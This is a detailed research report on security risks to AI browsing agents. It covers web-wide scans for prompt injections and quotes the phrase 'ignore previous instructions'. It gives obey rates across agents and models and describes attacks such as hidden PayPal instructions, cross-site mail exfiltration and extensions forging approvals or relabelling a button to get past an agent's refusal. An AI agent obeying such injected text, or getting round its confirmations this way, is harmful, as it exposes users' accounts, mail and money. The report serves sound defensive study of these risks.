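Li and Wang don't report how many products they tested or how many resisted, so we can't calculate a failure rate from these cases. They also chose targets where they expected to find something. But all the attacks used flaws that Google had already fixed, some of them long before. Chrome had reached version 140 by September 2025. If the tests took place around then, the three browsers with known versions were 18 to 20 versions behind, or roughly a year and a half.

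### When the attacker chooses the page

The crawler studies measured how often an automated browser encountered a hostile page while visiting a sample of the web. In these two studies, the servers instead opened addresses that someone had given them.

An automated browser's risk depends heavily on whether strangers can choose the pages it opens. If one page in a million attacks a current browser, an agent that opens a thousand pages a day from ordinary searches will come across an attacking page about every three years. If a stranger can submit an address to the same browser, the first attack can arrive in the first minute. The prevalence of hostile pages on the web doesn't affect this second risk, because the attacker needs only one page and knows that the browser will visit it.

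The exploit may still fail, but the attacker can try again on the browser's next visit. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 20 visits give the attacker an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can also use the first visit to identify the browser's version and prepare the right exploit for the second, whereas an ordinary hacked website usually gives the attacker no second chance at a visitor with the wrong browser.

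A security crawler is unlikely ever to find a page made for a single target. The attacker can create a new, unlinked address for each target, and so doesn't need to disguise the page from crawlers. A survey of the web could therefore report a rate of zero while such attacks were happening.

Submitting an address for a site's automated browser to visit can be very easy. Of the 254 domains that sent a browser to an address supplied by Musch and colleagues, 167 did so after the address was entered in a form. For 58, visiting the site with the address listed as the referrer was enough, because many sites run software that examines where their visitors come from.

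An attacker can be a customer of an AI service that uses server-side browsers. Anyone who can open an account can ask the service to read a page, and the request doesn't show whether the page is hostile. OpenAI has to assume that users of its cloud browser may be attackers, as does every company whose AI search product accepts links. An attack may harm the company and its other customers, since Li and Wang say such services typically share browsers among users and tasks.

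An agent in a user's own browser takes instructions from that user, so a stranger can't order it to open a page. But a stranger can email the user a link, and an agent sorting the inbox will probably follow it, though how likely this is depends on the model. The hotel agent also visits pages it finds by searching for Lisbon hotels, and the crawler studies measured visits of this kind.

In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested how readily agents follow links to sites their users never mentioned. They asked eight agents to find the cheapest shoes on a page whose product links led to other domains. When one of those links led to a harmless test page that Google lists as phishing, every agent except ChatGPT agent clicked it.

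Chrome and Firefox normally display a full-page warning before opening an address on Google's Safe Browsing list, which covers malware as well as phishing. Claude for Chrome and Anthropic's desktop agent showed that warning because they used the ordinary browser's protection. The other five agents that clicked the link opened the page without a warning, whereas a person who clicked it in Chrome would have had a chance to turn back.

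### How current are the browsers that agents use?

In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits wrote in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that many browsers with built-in agents run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches. It did not name the browsers or give figures for this claim, and its own tests were of attacks that use the model to get from one site to another.

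In September 2025, Ukani and colleagues checked the browser versions of eight agents by having each open a page that displays the details a browser sends about itself. Director, a cloud agent made by Browserbase, ran Chromium 124, which was 16 major versions out of date and had 340 publicly listed flaws. Browserbase had updated it to a current version by mid-November. The researchers reported no outdated browser for the other seven, which included ChatGPT agent, Perplexity's Comet browser, Google's Project Mariner and Claude for Chrome.

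That is much better than the servers of 2021, and it doesn't support a general claim that agents run old browsers. But the sample is small, and even if the eight had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about half. They were also well-known commercial products, whose makers have more staff and more to lose than a company that builds an agent for its own use. And the test relied on what each browser reported about itself, which Musch and colleagues had found to be unreliable, though an agent's maker has less reason to falsify this than the operator of a secret crawler.

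How well an agent's browser is kept up to date depends largely on where the browser comes from. Claude for Chrome runs in the user's own copy of Chrome, so it gets Google's updates and the normal sandbox. Its general release in August 2026, which *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) cites, therefore put many agents into browsers that Google was already updating. The same is true of the agent features that Google builds into Chrome. For these products, the agent's browser should be no easier to exploit than the user's, because they are the same browser.

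Browser Use, an open-source agent, looks for an installed copy of Chrome and opens it with a separate profile. If it doesn't find one, it uses the copy of Chromium that came with Playwright. The same agent may run a current browser on one computer and a much older one on another, without the user noticing. Comet is a complete browser, so Perplexity has to release a new version to include each of Google's fixes. A cloud agent depends entirely on its operator for browser updates.

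Outsiders can find it hard to check how up to date an AI browser is. Chromium Drift, a public dashboard, shows how many versions the main Chromium-based browsers are behind Chrome. In a Hacker News discussion in May 2026, the dashboard's creator said that Perplexity offers no automatic way to look up the version of its Comet browser and blocks automated downloads, so the dashboard had to rely on a third-party download site. Another participant then worked out how to get the version number from Comet's update service.

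A browser with an older version number can still have recent security fixes. Google maintains a slower release channel called Extended Stable, and some browser makers follow it and add security fixes from newer versions. When the dashboard showed Vivaldi, a browser for people, as one version behind, participants pointed out that its latest update contained the security fixes from the newer version. This can explain a gap of one or two versions, but is unlikely to explain a gap of 16.

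The number of versions a browser is behind is also becoming harder to interpret, because Chrome moved to a two-week release cycle in September 2026. A browser five versions behind used to be about 20 weeks out of date, but now it is about 10. Anyone who limits how outdated an agent's browser can be should therefore count the days since the oldest security fix it lacks, rather than the versions.

### People also use outdated browsers

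The comparison so far has been with Chrome on a well-kept computer, but people also open web pages on televisions, e-readers, games consoles and cars. For *Shiny Shells, Rusty Cores* (2025), Franken, Claeys and colleagues collected results for 53 products by asking volunteers to open test pages on their own devices. The browsers generally supported the standard security policies, but many used outdated engines, some of which were already obsolete when the product went on sale. ITdaily's *Outdated built-in web browsers create security risks that are difficult to resolve* reports that some engines were more than three years old on delivery. The researchers confirmed the risk by reproducing known flaws on such browsers.

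People operate these browsers themselves, but the software fell behind because manufacturers built an engine into a product and then had little reason to keep updating it. A company with a screenshot feature that still works is in much the same position. The volunteers chose themselves, so the study can't show what share of all such devices is outdated, but it does show that browsers operated by people can be outdated too.

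Even a major phone maker can be slow to update its browser. In April 2026, researchers published an attack on Samsung's own browser on the Galaxy S25, according to CyberInsider's *Samsung Galaxy S25 ships browser vulnerable to RCE and XSS attacks*. The browser contained a six-month-old version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with several publicly known flaws. The researchers could extend the attack to run code on other websites that the user visited. Samsung has since fixed this vulnerability, but it doesn't publish which Chromium version the browser now uses on Android, and Notebookcheck found contradictory public evidence about the version.

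## How often do pages carry instructions for agents, and do agents obey?

An up-to-date browser protects an agent from old exploits, but it displays malicious instructions in a hotel review like any other text. Assessing this risk requires knowing how many pages carry such instructions and how often agents obey them, the same two figures that the crawler studies gave for exploits. The best scan so far found instructions for AI systems on about eight pages in a million, and most were meant to disrupt or turn away AI crawlers. How often agents obey depends heavily on the test, with results published in 2026 ranging from zero to nearly 80%.

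### A scan of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion URLs, about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Reading every page with a model would have taken too much computing, so the team searched for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches, grouping near-identical ones, and discarded tutorials, news articles and other text that only discussed prompt injection. This left 12,075 of the 27,860 matches.

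The remaining injections were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in a million, and on 285 hosts, or about 1 in 87,000. Between 2005 and 2007, roughly one page in a thousand exposed an unpatched Internet Explorer to an exploit, so injections were more than a hundred times rarer. The injection count includes jokes and copyright notices as well as real attacks, so real attacks were even rarer.

Pages that carry instructions for agents cluster, as malicious pages did in the 2000s. Khodayari and colleagues also used two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought their total to 15,387 injections. Just 54 templates account for 95% of these. Variations on a request to tell a story appeared on 1,463 pages, all on two hosts. The owner of one large site could therefore noticeably change the share of pages that carry instructions by adding or deleting a single line.

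Eight in a million is a minimum. A phrase search finds crude injections but would miss a review that politely recommends an extra step without using any of the listed phrases. The search also misses text in images and in most other languages. Common Crawl contains few pages from social media or from behind logins, and it wouldn't contain pages that a server shows only to agents.

However, many of these injections would never reach a browsing agent. About half of the 15,387 were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but the browser neither displays nor adds to the DOM. Another 4,608 were in ordinary HTML elements. When the team loaded those pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the injections had gone and only 236 were visible. An agent that works from screenshots would have received only those 236, so the prevalence of injections, like that of exploits, depends partly on the visitor.

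Injections stay on pages much longer than drive-by downlods did. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. In 2012, popular sites that served drive-by downloads stayed malicious for about 36 hours on average. Site owners wanted to remove those attacks, which came from intruders and malicious advertisements, but the owners themselves had written 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl.

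### What the instructions are for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 injections by apparent aim. The table lists the main aims, and a page can count towards several.

| Apparent aim | Pages | Hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the model produce nonsense or endless text | 6,987 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 2,356 | 245 |
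| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 1,460 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,257 | 139 |
| Run a destructive command | 141 | 24 |
| Reveal secrets or the model's own instructions | 10 | 10 |

The pages in the last two rows come closest to doing what an exploit does, and there are at most 151 of them. Even if all of them were on Common Crawl, they would make up about one in eight million of its pages. Adding every page whose purpose was unclear would raise the figure to between one and two in a million.

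Reviews that carry injected instructions are also rare, at least those that a phrase search can detect. Comments and other user posts contained 220 of the Common Crawl injections, on 127 pages, or about one page in nine million. Rates were also comparatively low on air travel sites and on the most popular sites.

Promotion is probably the more likely problem for the hotel agent. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes a Costa Rican spa whose website hid instructions to write only positive things about it and compare it favourably with competitors. An agent that obeyed similar text on a hotel's page might book the wrong room but wouldn't give away the user's mail.

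### Attacks that security companies have found

Google ran a similar scan on several monthly releases of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, and published the results in April 2026. It searched for common phrases, used its Gemini model to check whether the text belonged on the page, and had people review the results. Most of the findings were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One site directed AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

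Google also found a small number of injections meant to steal data, and several websites with commands to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. The people who wrote them mostly seemed to be experimenting or joking, and hadn't adopted the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple it in a year. Google doesn't give the number of pages, so the increase could come from just a few.

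Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more determined attackers. One page told agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another told them to buy running shoes, in text placed outside the visible area of the page. A page advertising fake military glasses contained 24 injections, hidden in different ways, meant to get it past an AI system that checks advertisements. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a real ad checker.

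Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of Unit 42's detections, compared with about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. Unit 42's detections come from its own security monitoring, and it gives no total. Its percentages, like Google's 10% from 2007, are therefore of little use for estimating the chance of meeting such a page.

Still, security companies keep finding payment instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes live cases from Forcepoint, including full instructions for a PayPal payment. So some people are trying to make money from browsing agents, though they are a small minority of those who write text for agents to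 read.

### How often do agents obey?

In 2025, agents usually obeyed malicious instructions in tests by Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (*Mind the Web*). The team tried nine kinds of harmful action on four agents, including Browser Use and OpenAI's Operator. The actions included turning on the user's camera, stealing passwords and posting under the user's name. Success rates were between 80% and 100%. The team disguised the attacks as help with the user's task and avoided commands such as "ignore the previous instructions". One attack used a false system note instructing the agent to visit another website for a more complete analysis. The attacker only needed to post a comment or buy an advertisement.

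Researchers wrote those attacks themselves, whereas Khodayari and colleagues tested injections that people had put on the web. They gave 100 of these to 13 models, each in four formats, and asked for a summary of the page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, did so in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%), and small open models in 50 of 1,200 (4.2%).

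Models obeyed injected instructions 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that an injection was hidden, and 1.1% of the time when they received its HTML or a structured snapshot. The rate was lowest, at 0.2%, for the server's raw response, but about a quarter of those runs ended in an error because the input was too long for the model. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

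The models in this test could only write a summary. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whole agents, each made up of a model and a harness, the software that controls what the model receives from a page and turns its answers into clicks and typing. The study ran every combination of six open-source harness configurations and seven models on 158 injection tasks, which placed the attack in visible text, hidden text, links and other locations.

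Wu and colleagues set the attacks in advance and used only types that at least two earlier studies had shown to work. They counted each task once, and an attack succeeded if the agent carried out the unsafe action. An agent can appear to resist an attack because it isn't able to carry it out, so the team also gave it the same task without the attack and excluded cases where it failed both.

| Agent | Injection tasks in which the attack succeeded |
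| --- | --- |
| SeeAct | 49.4% |
| Browser Use, with screenshots | 40.6% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.8% |
| Browser Use, text only | 35.4% |
| Agent-E | 25.2% |
| Claude Computer Use (Haiku 4.5) | 16.7% |
| Gemini Computer Use (3.7 Flash) | 14.3% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.0% |

The open-source figures are averages over the seven models. The averages for individual models range only from 27.8% to 37.6%, so the choice of harness mattered more than the choice of model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests from users evidently doesn't teach it to ignore instructions in a malicious page. Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed 3.3% of harmful user requests but 36.0% of these injections.

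However, this test's rates overstate how often an injected sentence changed what the agent did. Some tasks had no injected text, only an opportunity to do something unsafe, such as a credit-card field on a page for choosing a course. SeeAct took the unsafe action in 50.0% of those tasks, slightly more often than when the page contained an injection. An agent that fills in every field it finds will give away a card number without being told to.

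### Results for newer models

The models Wu and colleagues tested are mostly older than the ones in current products, and Anthropic's recent results are much better. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines many techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and 8.0% of the attacks succeeded. Improved safeguards reduced that to 1.4%.

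In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection, including in browsers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the 3/*n* rule used for the crawls suggests a true success rate below about 2.3% for attacks of that kind. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as more capable.

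Whether Anthropic's models resist injections better than OpenAI's and Google's depends on the test. In late 2025 the security firm Gray Swan tested several models with strong injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Opus 4.5 did better than models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, against which success rates were as high as 92%. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, however, GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5, at 36.5%, and Google's commercial agent did slightly better than Anthropic's. OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since then.

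The main results measure different things, so the lowest percentage doesn't necessarily belong to the safest agent.

| Test | Attacks | What the rate counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khodayari and colleagues, closed models | 100 injections from the web, fixed | Summaries | 0.6% |
| Wu and colleagues, commercial agents | 158 tasks, fixed | Tasks | 14.3% and 16.7% |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 in Chrome with safeguards | Adaptive | Individual attacks | 1.4% |
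| Gray Swan, Opus 4.5 | Strong injections, repeated | Success within 100 attempts | 63% |
| Gray Swan, Opus 5 | Repeated | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 in a browser | Anthropic's own scenarios | Scenarios | 0% of 129 |

A test that contains only known attacks can give too favourable a result, because a good score may not carry over to new attacks. In June 2026, for example, the security firm LayerX tricked AI browsers into acting as if they were playing a game with its own rules. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reports that all six products tested leaked data and that most of the vendors had not yet fixed the problem. LayerX published its attack before Opus 5 came out, so it doesn't contradict the 0%.

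### What a persistent attacker can achieve

A real attacker can repeat an attack that a fixed test tries only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 can test this formula because they cover 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

| Attempts | Calculated from 4.7% per attempt | Measured |
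| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

In a test with one attempt per attack, Opus 4.5 would have seemed safe about 95% of the time, but an attacker with 100 attempts usually got through. The formula, which assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success everywhere, is fairly accurate for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's success with 100, so at least one of those assumptions must be wrong.

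The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose the attacks had a 7.5% chance per attempt against 63% of the targets and no chance against the rest. The formula would then give 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Three numbers aren't enough to prove this explanation, but if it is right, repeating an attack helps only where the model has a weakness.

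A later model, Opus 4.6, shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the chance without safeguards would have been almost 100%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

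For Opus 5, the 2.0% after 15 attempts would grow to about 13% after 100 if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. The results for the earlier models suggest the real figure would be lower, as long as the attacker keeps using attacks of the same quality.

An attacker may be able to make these attempts without the victim noticing. Anyone can subscribe to the same agent, test different wordings on a private page, and publish only the one that works best. The victim's agent then encounters a single injection that has already worked on the same model. A fixed test understates the danger from a skilled attacker mainly because its attacks were chosen without knowing how this particular agent would respond. Putting many attempts on one page, as the fake glasses advertisement did, is cruder and gives the model more chances to detect the attack.

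The fixed tests may better reflect the risk on the ordinary web. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were static text from a few templates, with no sign that anyone had tuned them to a particular agent. For those pages, the single-attempt rate is a better guide to an agent's risk than the repeated-attempt rate, which is more relevant when someone is trying to steal from that agent's user specifically.

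### Patching a browser and training a model

Browser exploits stop working once the browser maker fixes the flaw they depend on. Prompt injection has no equivalent flaw to fix, because a model has no reliable marker of which parts of its input it should obey.

Developers can train a model to resist known attacks, but they can't remove its ability to follow instructions, because the agent needs it to work. The model also can't ignore all instructions on a page, since a task may require it to follow one such as "enter your dates before choosing a room."

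A known injection can therefore still work occasionally on a model trained to resist it, and a new wording may work more often. Google says prompt injection is not a problem that you "solve" and move on from. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved. No setting or version number guarantees that an agent is fully patched against prompt injection, which is one reason Chrome also limits what its agent may do, regardless of the model's output.

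Patching a browser and retraining a model differ less in practice than in principle. A fully patched browser still contains flaws that nobody has reported, and one that is 16 versions behind may be a greater danger than a model that follows one strong injection in a thousand. Model updates can also reach users faster, because most agents send their requests to a model on the vendor's servers. The vendor can replace that model for every user at once, while a browser fix may not take effect for weeks, until the user restarts the browser. But retraining can change the model's behaviour in unexpected ways, so the vendor has to test the old attacks again on each new model.

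The attacker's costs differ more. Epoch AI spent about $1,000 on computing for each Firefox exploit, and the next update could make it useless. An injection takes a few sentences to write, and its author doesn't need to know which browser the agent uses. LayerX's game worked on six products, whereas the DarkSword group's iPhone exploit didn't work against Chrome. Code still does more damage when it works, because the attacker doesn't need the model to follow instructions. But text is cheaper, easier to place on other people's websites and usable against many agents at once, so the low numbers in the 2026 scans could rise quickly if criminals find it profitable.

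## What does an attacker gain when the agent is signed in?

The harm from a successful attack depends on what the agent can reach at that moment. The hotel agent is signed in to a mail account and to a travel account with a saved payment card. An attacker might control only what the model does next, or the process that handles one page, or the whole machine, or a server that many users share. The table shows what each kind of control gives the attacker if the agent uses desktop Chrome with site isolation on.

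| The attacker controls | Act in an account | Read the other accounts | Copy session cookies | Reach other users' tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model, through injected text | Yes, within the agent's permissions | Yes | Usually not, unless the agent can run scripts or read files | No |
| Code in one page's process | Only on that page's site | No | At most that site's | No |
| Code outside the browser sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes, for every site in that browser | Only if they share the machine |
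| A shared server | Yes | Yes | Yes, for every session on it | Yes |

### From one obeyed sentence to a shared server

If the model follows the malicious instructions in the guest review, the attacker can use the agent to forward the user's mail, cancel the booking or spend money on the saved card. The travel site probably shows only the card's last four digits, so the attacker can use the card there but not copy it. The cookies stay in the browser, so the attacker loses control when the agent stops following the instructions.

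Obeying even a few instructions can have lasting effects if the agent can read the user's mailbox, which receives login codes and password-reset links for other accounts. The browser maker Brave demonstrated this in 2025 on Perplexity's Comet. Futurism's *Always Only Do the Following* describes how hidden text in a Reddit post sent the agent to the user's Gmail to fetch a one-time password, which gave full access to the user's Perplexity account. Brave reported the flaw in July and later said it appeared to be patched.

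Injected text can also lead an agent to give someone else access. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes browser agents that authorised access their task had never mentioned. Such an authorisation usually works from any computer until the user revokes it, so it gives the attacker much of what a stolen cookie would.

An attacker can do more damage when the agent has more tools. According to the OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026), researchers at Zenity Labs found that a malicious calendar invitation could make Comet send out local files and steal credentials from the password manager 1Password. Perplexity released patches, but some weaknesses remained in the default settings. An attacker who did this to the hotel agent could get into accounts the agent had never signed in to.

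An attacker usually gains less from an exploit that stays inside one renderer process than from a successful injection. Site isolation would stop an exploit on a small hotel's hostile page from reaching the user's inbox or travel account. An exploit in one of the travel site's own pages would be worse, because that process holds the user's booking details. But a script that the travel site includes directly, such as one from an advertising network, can usually read those details without an exploit.

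Code that escapes the sandbox can act without going through the model. In the user's own browser, it can steal the cookies for every signed-in site, including a bank unrelated to the hotel booking, and read the user's files. With the cookies, the attacker can keep using the accounts after the agent has finished, without triggering its confirmation prompts, until the sessions expire or the user ends them.

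If the agent's browser runs in a container with its own profile, the attacker gets only that profile's sessions, unless the attacker's code also breaks out of the container. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) warn in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* that such a breakout could let the attacker move on to other agents and data stores. They rate the threat as medium, based on its likelihood and impact.

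On a shared server, an attack can harm people whose agents never opened the hostile page. Tencent's researchers gained control of servers behind three AI products. An attacker with that much control could read other users' tasks, copy the cookies in their browsers and change the answers they receive. The number of victims depends on how many users' tasks the server handles before anyone notices the attack, and on whether the operator gives each task a separate virtual machine.

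### How an agent carries data from one site to another

The same-origin policy prevents a hotel's page from reading the user's inbox, but an agent can move the same data without breaking the policy:

1. The agent reads the travel site's page, and the text of the guest review enters the model's context.
2. Following the review, the agent opens the mail site. The browser automatically sends the user's session cookie, and the mail provider returns the messages.
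3. The messages enter the same context as the review.
4. The agent opens an address or fills in a form that passes part of the messages to the attacker.

The same-origin policy doesn't apply here because no site's script reads another site's data. The policy has also never limited the user, who can, in the University of Washington's example, copy a bank account number from one tab and paste it into another. An agent can do the same, but text on a page can change what the agent copies and where it pastes it. Security researchers call a program that uses its real authority for the wrong party a confused deputy.

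How easily this happens depends on the browser's design. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with built-in agents, including ChatGPT Atlas and Chrome with Gemini, and found that their makers differed widely on what the agent may do with web content. In the least restrictive browsers, a hostile site whose injection succeeded could use the agent to steal content from other sites. According to the University of Washington, four of the seven created ways around the same-origin policy, and the researchers carried out a working attack on one.

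### Trail of Bits' trust zones

Trail of Bits describes the problem in terms of four trust zones, which are parts of the system that should exchange data only under control:

- The **chat context** contains the conversation and the agent software's local state.
- **Third-party servers** run the model, if another company provides it.
- **Browsing origins** are the websites the user visits, each with its own private data.
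- The **external network** is the rest of the internet, including attackers' sites.

The company sorts unwanted movements of data between these zones into four classes. The hotel examples show that the same movements also occur in a legitimate booking.

| Class | Movement of data | In the hotel task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat context | The agent reads a guest review |
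| CTX_IN | From a browsing origin into the chat context | The agent finds the conference dates in the user's mail |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the chat context into a browsing origin | The agent enters the dates in the travel account |
| CTX_OUT | From the chat context to the external network | The agent checks those dates on an unknown hotel's website |

A browser that blocked all four would be safe, but it couldn't book the hotel. The danger grows when they are combined. With INJECTION alone, an attacker can plant false information in the agent's answer. With CTX_OUT as well, the attacker can extract the conversation, and with all three of INJECTION, CTX_OUT and CTX_IN, the attacker can extract data from the user's accounts.

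Trail of Bits demonstrated the full combination on a real product. The researchers placed instructions in a document that a user then asked the agent to summarise. Instead, the agent opened another website where the user was signed in. The browser reused the user's cookies, so the site treated the agent as the user. The agent found the user's name there and tried to open a web address containing it.

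The address belonged to a well-known website that the researchers didn't control, but anyone able to watch unencrypted address lookups could have read the name in it. A list of approved websites would not have prevented this leak. Trail of Bits compares the attack to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request with the user's cookies. The same-origin policy normally keeps the attacker from reading the reply to a forged request, but here the agent reads the reply and passes it on.

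Some other attacks did not need to move data between sites. A direct message on Instagram made an agent collect contact names or pieces of other messages when the user asked for a summary of the page. The agent could send these out through Instagram's chat if it had a tool for using the page. Similarly, a guest review is already on the site where the user has a travel account. In another test, a page made the agent sign the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information by mistake.

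Trail of Bits doesn't name the products, because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. It also gives no success rates, so its tests show that these attacks can work but not how often they do.

### Flaws in the software between the model and the browser

The attacks above worked only if the model followed instructions in a web page's text. Researchers have also found ordinary bugs in the software that connects models to browsers. Some of these let an attacker's command reach the model as if the user had typed it, so training the model to distrust web pages doesn't address them.

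| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What researchers showed or described | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-47241 in Browser Use | An agent that would open a crafted address | Access to sites outside the permitted list, including internal services | Version 0.1.45, by May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-0628 in Chrome's Gemini panel | A malicious extension in the user's browser | Camera, microphone, local files and screenshots | January 2026 |
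| ShadowPrompt in Claude for Chrome | A visit to any hostile page | Lasting access to Gmail, Drive and contacts | January and February 2026 |
| ClaudeBleed in Claude for Chrome | Any other extension, even one without special permissions | Mail, Drive files and private GitHub code | Partial in May 2026 |

ShadowPrompt is the closest of the four to a drive-by download. The security company Koi found that Anthropic's extension accepted commands from any address under claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted a CAPTCHA from Arkose Labs, and an old version of the CAPTCHA let any website run its own script at that address. A hostile page could therefore load the CAPTCHA invisibly and send Claude a command without the user clicking anything. In Koi's demonstration, the attacker obtained a token that gave lasting access to the user's Google account, so hijacking an agent that can run scripts on a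 page may give an attacker more than control of the agent's next few actions.

By then the extension had more than 3 million users. Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. Anthropic's fix of 15 January made the extension accept commands only from claude.ai itself, and Arkose Labs repaired the CAPTCHA on 19 February. Keeping Chrome up to date would not have protected users in the meantime, because neither mistake was in the browser.

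Even after that fix, the extension trusted every script that ran on claude.ai, including scripts run by other extensions. In April 2026 LayerX reported the resulting flaw, ClaudeBleed. LayerX's test extension had no special permissions, but it could make Claude share a Drive file named "Top Secret" with an outsider and copy code from a private GitHub repository. It could also make Claude email an outsider a summary of the user's last five messages and then delete the sent copy.

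Claude asked for confirmation before such actions, but the test extension could repeatedly send approval in the user's name. When Claude refused to share a file, the researchers used the extension to rename the "Share" button "Request feedback", and Claude clicked it. A confirmation step protects the user only if the attacker can't answer it, and a model can't reliably judge an action if the attacker can change what it sees on the page.

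Anthropic added an approval step in its own side panel on 6 May, but LayerX found ways around it. Anthropic also limited outside commands to nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this stopped other extensions from writing their own commands, but they could still start any of the nine tasks. Three of these read the user's mail, latest Google document or calendar. In the default mode, the user had to approve the action, but users could turn that mode off. Manifold Security found this remaining weakness and reported it in May, but Anthropic had not patched it by 14 July.

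The following month, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that Claude would, by default, approve actions it judged safe without asking the user. A classifier compares each action with the user's original request. The announcement doesn't mention ClaudeBleed. This check should help against a poisoned review, since forwarding mail has nothing to do with booking a hotel. It would probably help less against a command that appears to come from the user, because the classifier would then compare the action with the attacker's request.

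Google's flaw also involved misplaced trust. Chrome's Gemini panel loads a web app that users can also open in an ordinary tab. Extensions are allowed to change web pages in tabs, but Chrome gives the app much greater powers when it runs in the panel. Unit 42 found that an extension with basic permissions could insert its own code into the app in the panel and use those powers to turn on the camera, read local files and take screenshots of other tabs. The user had to open Gemini but didn't have to approve anything. Unit 42 reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January, before Unit 42 published the details.

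Other agents besides Gemini and Claude had this weakness. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describes BragJack, a demonstration in which one malicious extension took over the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude for Chrome. Google and Microsoft have issued patches. An attacker has to get the extension into the browser first, so counts of hostile web pages don't measure this risk. But Unit 42 notes that criminals have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and sent malicious updates to people who already had them.

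The flaw in Browser Use was in a safeguard that lets developers give the agent a list of permitted domains. Version 0.1.44 misread some web addresses, so it could approve one that appeared to lead to a permitted site but led somewhere else, including to services on the agent's own machine. Mudryi and colleagues scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 because it disabled the project's only restriction of this kind. Its score in the public record is 4.0, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025). The lower score includes no loss of confidential data from the bypass alone, while the researchers considered what an attacker could do by combining it with an injection.

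Mudryi and colleagues also obtained passwords that the model never received. Browser Use sent the model placeholders instead, and put the real values back when the agent filled in a form. In the demonstration, a GitHub issue contained instructions for the agent to submit the placeholders to another website, where the software would then fill in the real passwords. Hiding a password from the model therefore isn't enough if the model can decide where to use it.

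### Leaving the browser without an exploit

An agent that also controls the user's computer can give an attacker a way out of the browser sandbox. Anthropic's Dispatch feature lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their computer. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman showed in November 2026 that an extension with control over claude.ai could also use Dispatch. The test extension sent Claude four messages asking it to install a software package and clicked the "Allow" buttons itself. Claude hesitated at first, but went ahead after a reassuring message in the user's name. The package opened the Calculator app, but a real attacker's package could have stolen files.

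The attacker needed a malicious extension and a desktop agent that accepted its messages, but didn't need to exploit any flaws in the browser. The agent could be on a different computer signed in to the same Claude account, though Weizman didn't test that.

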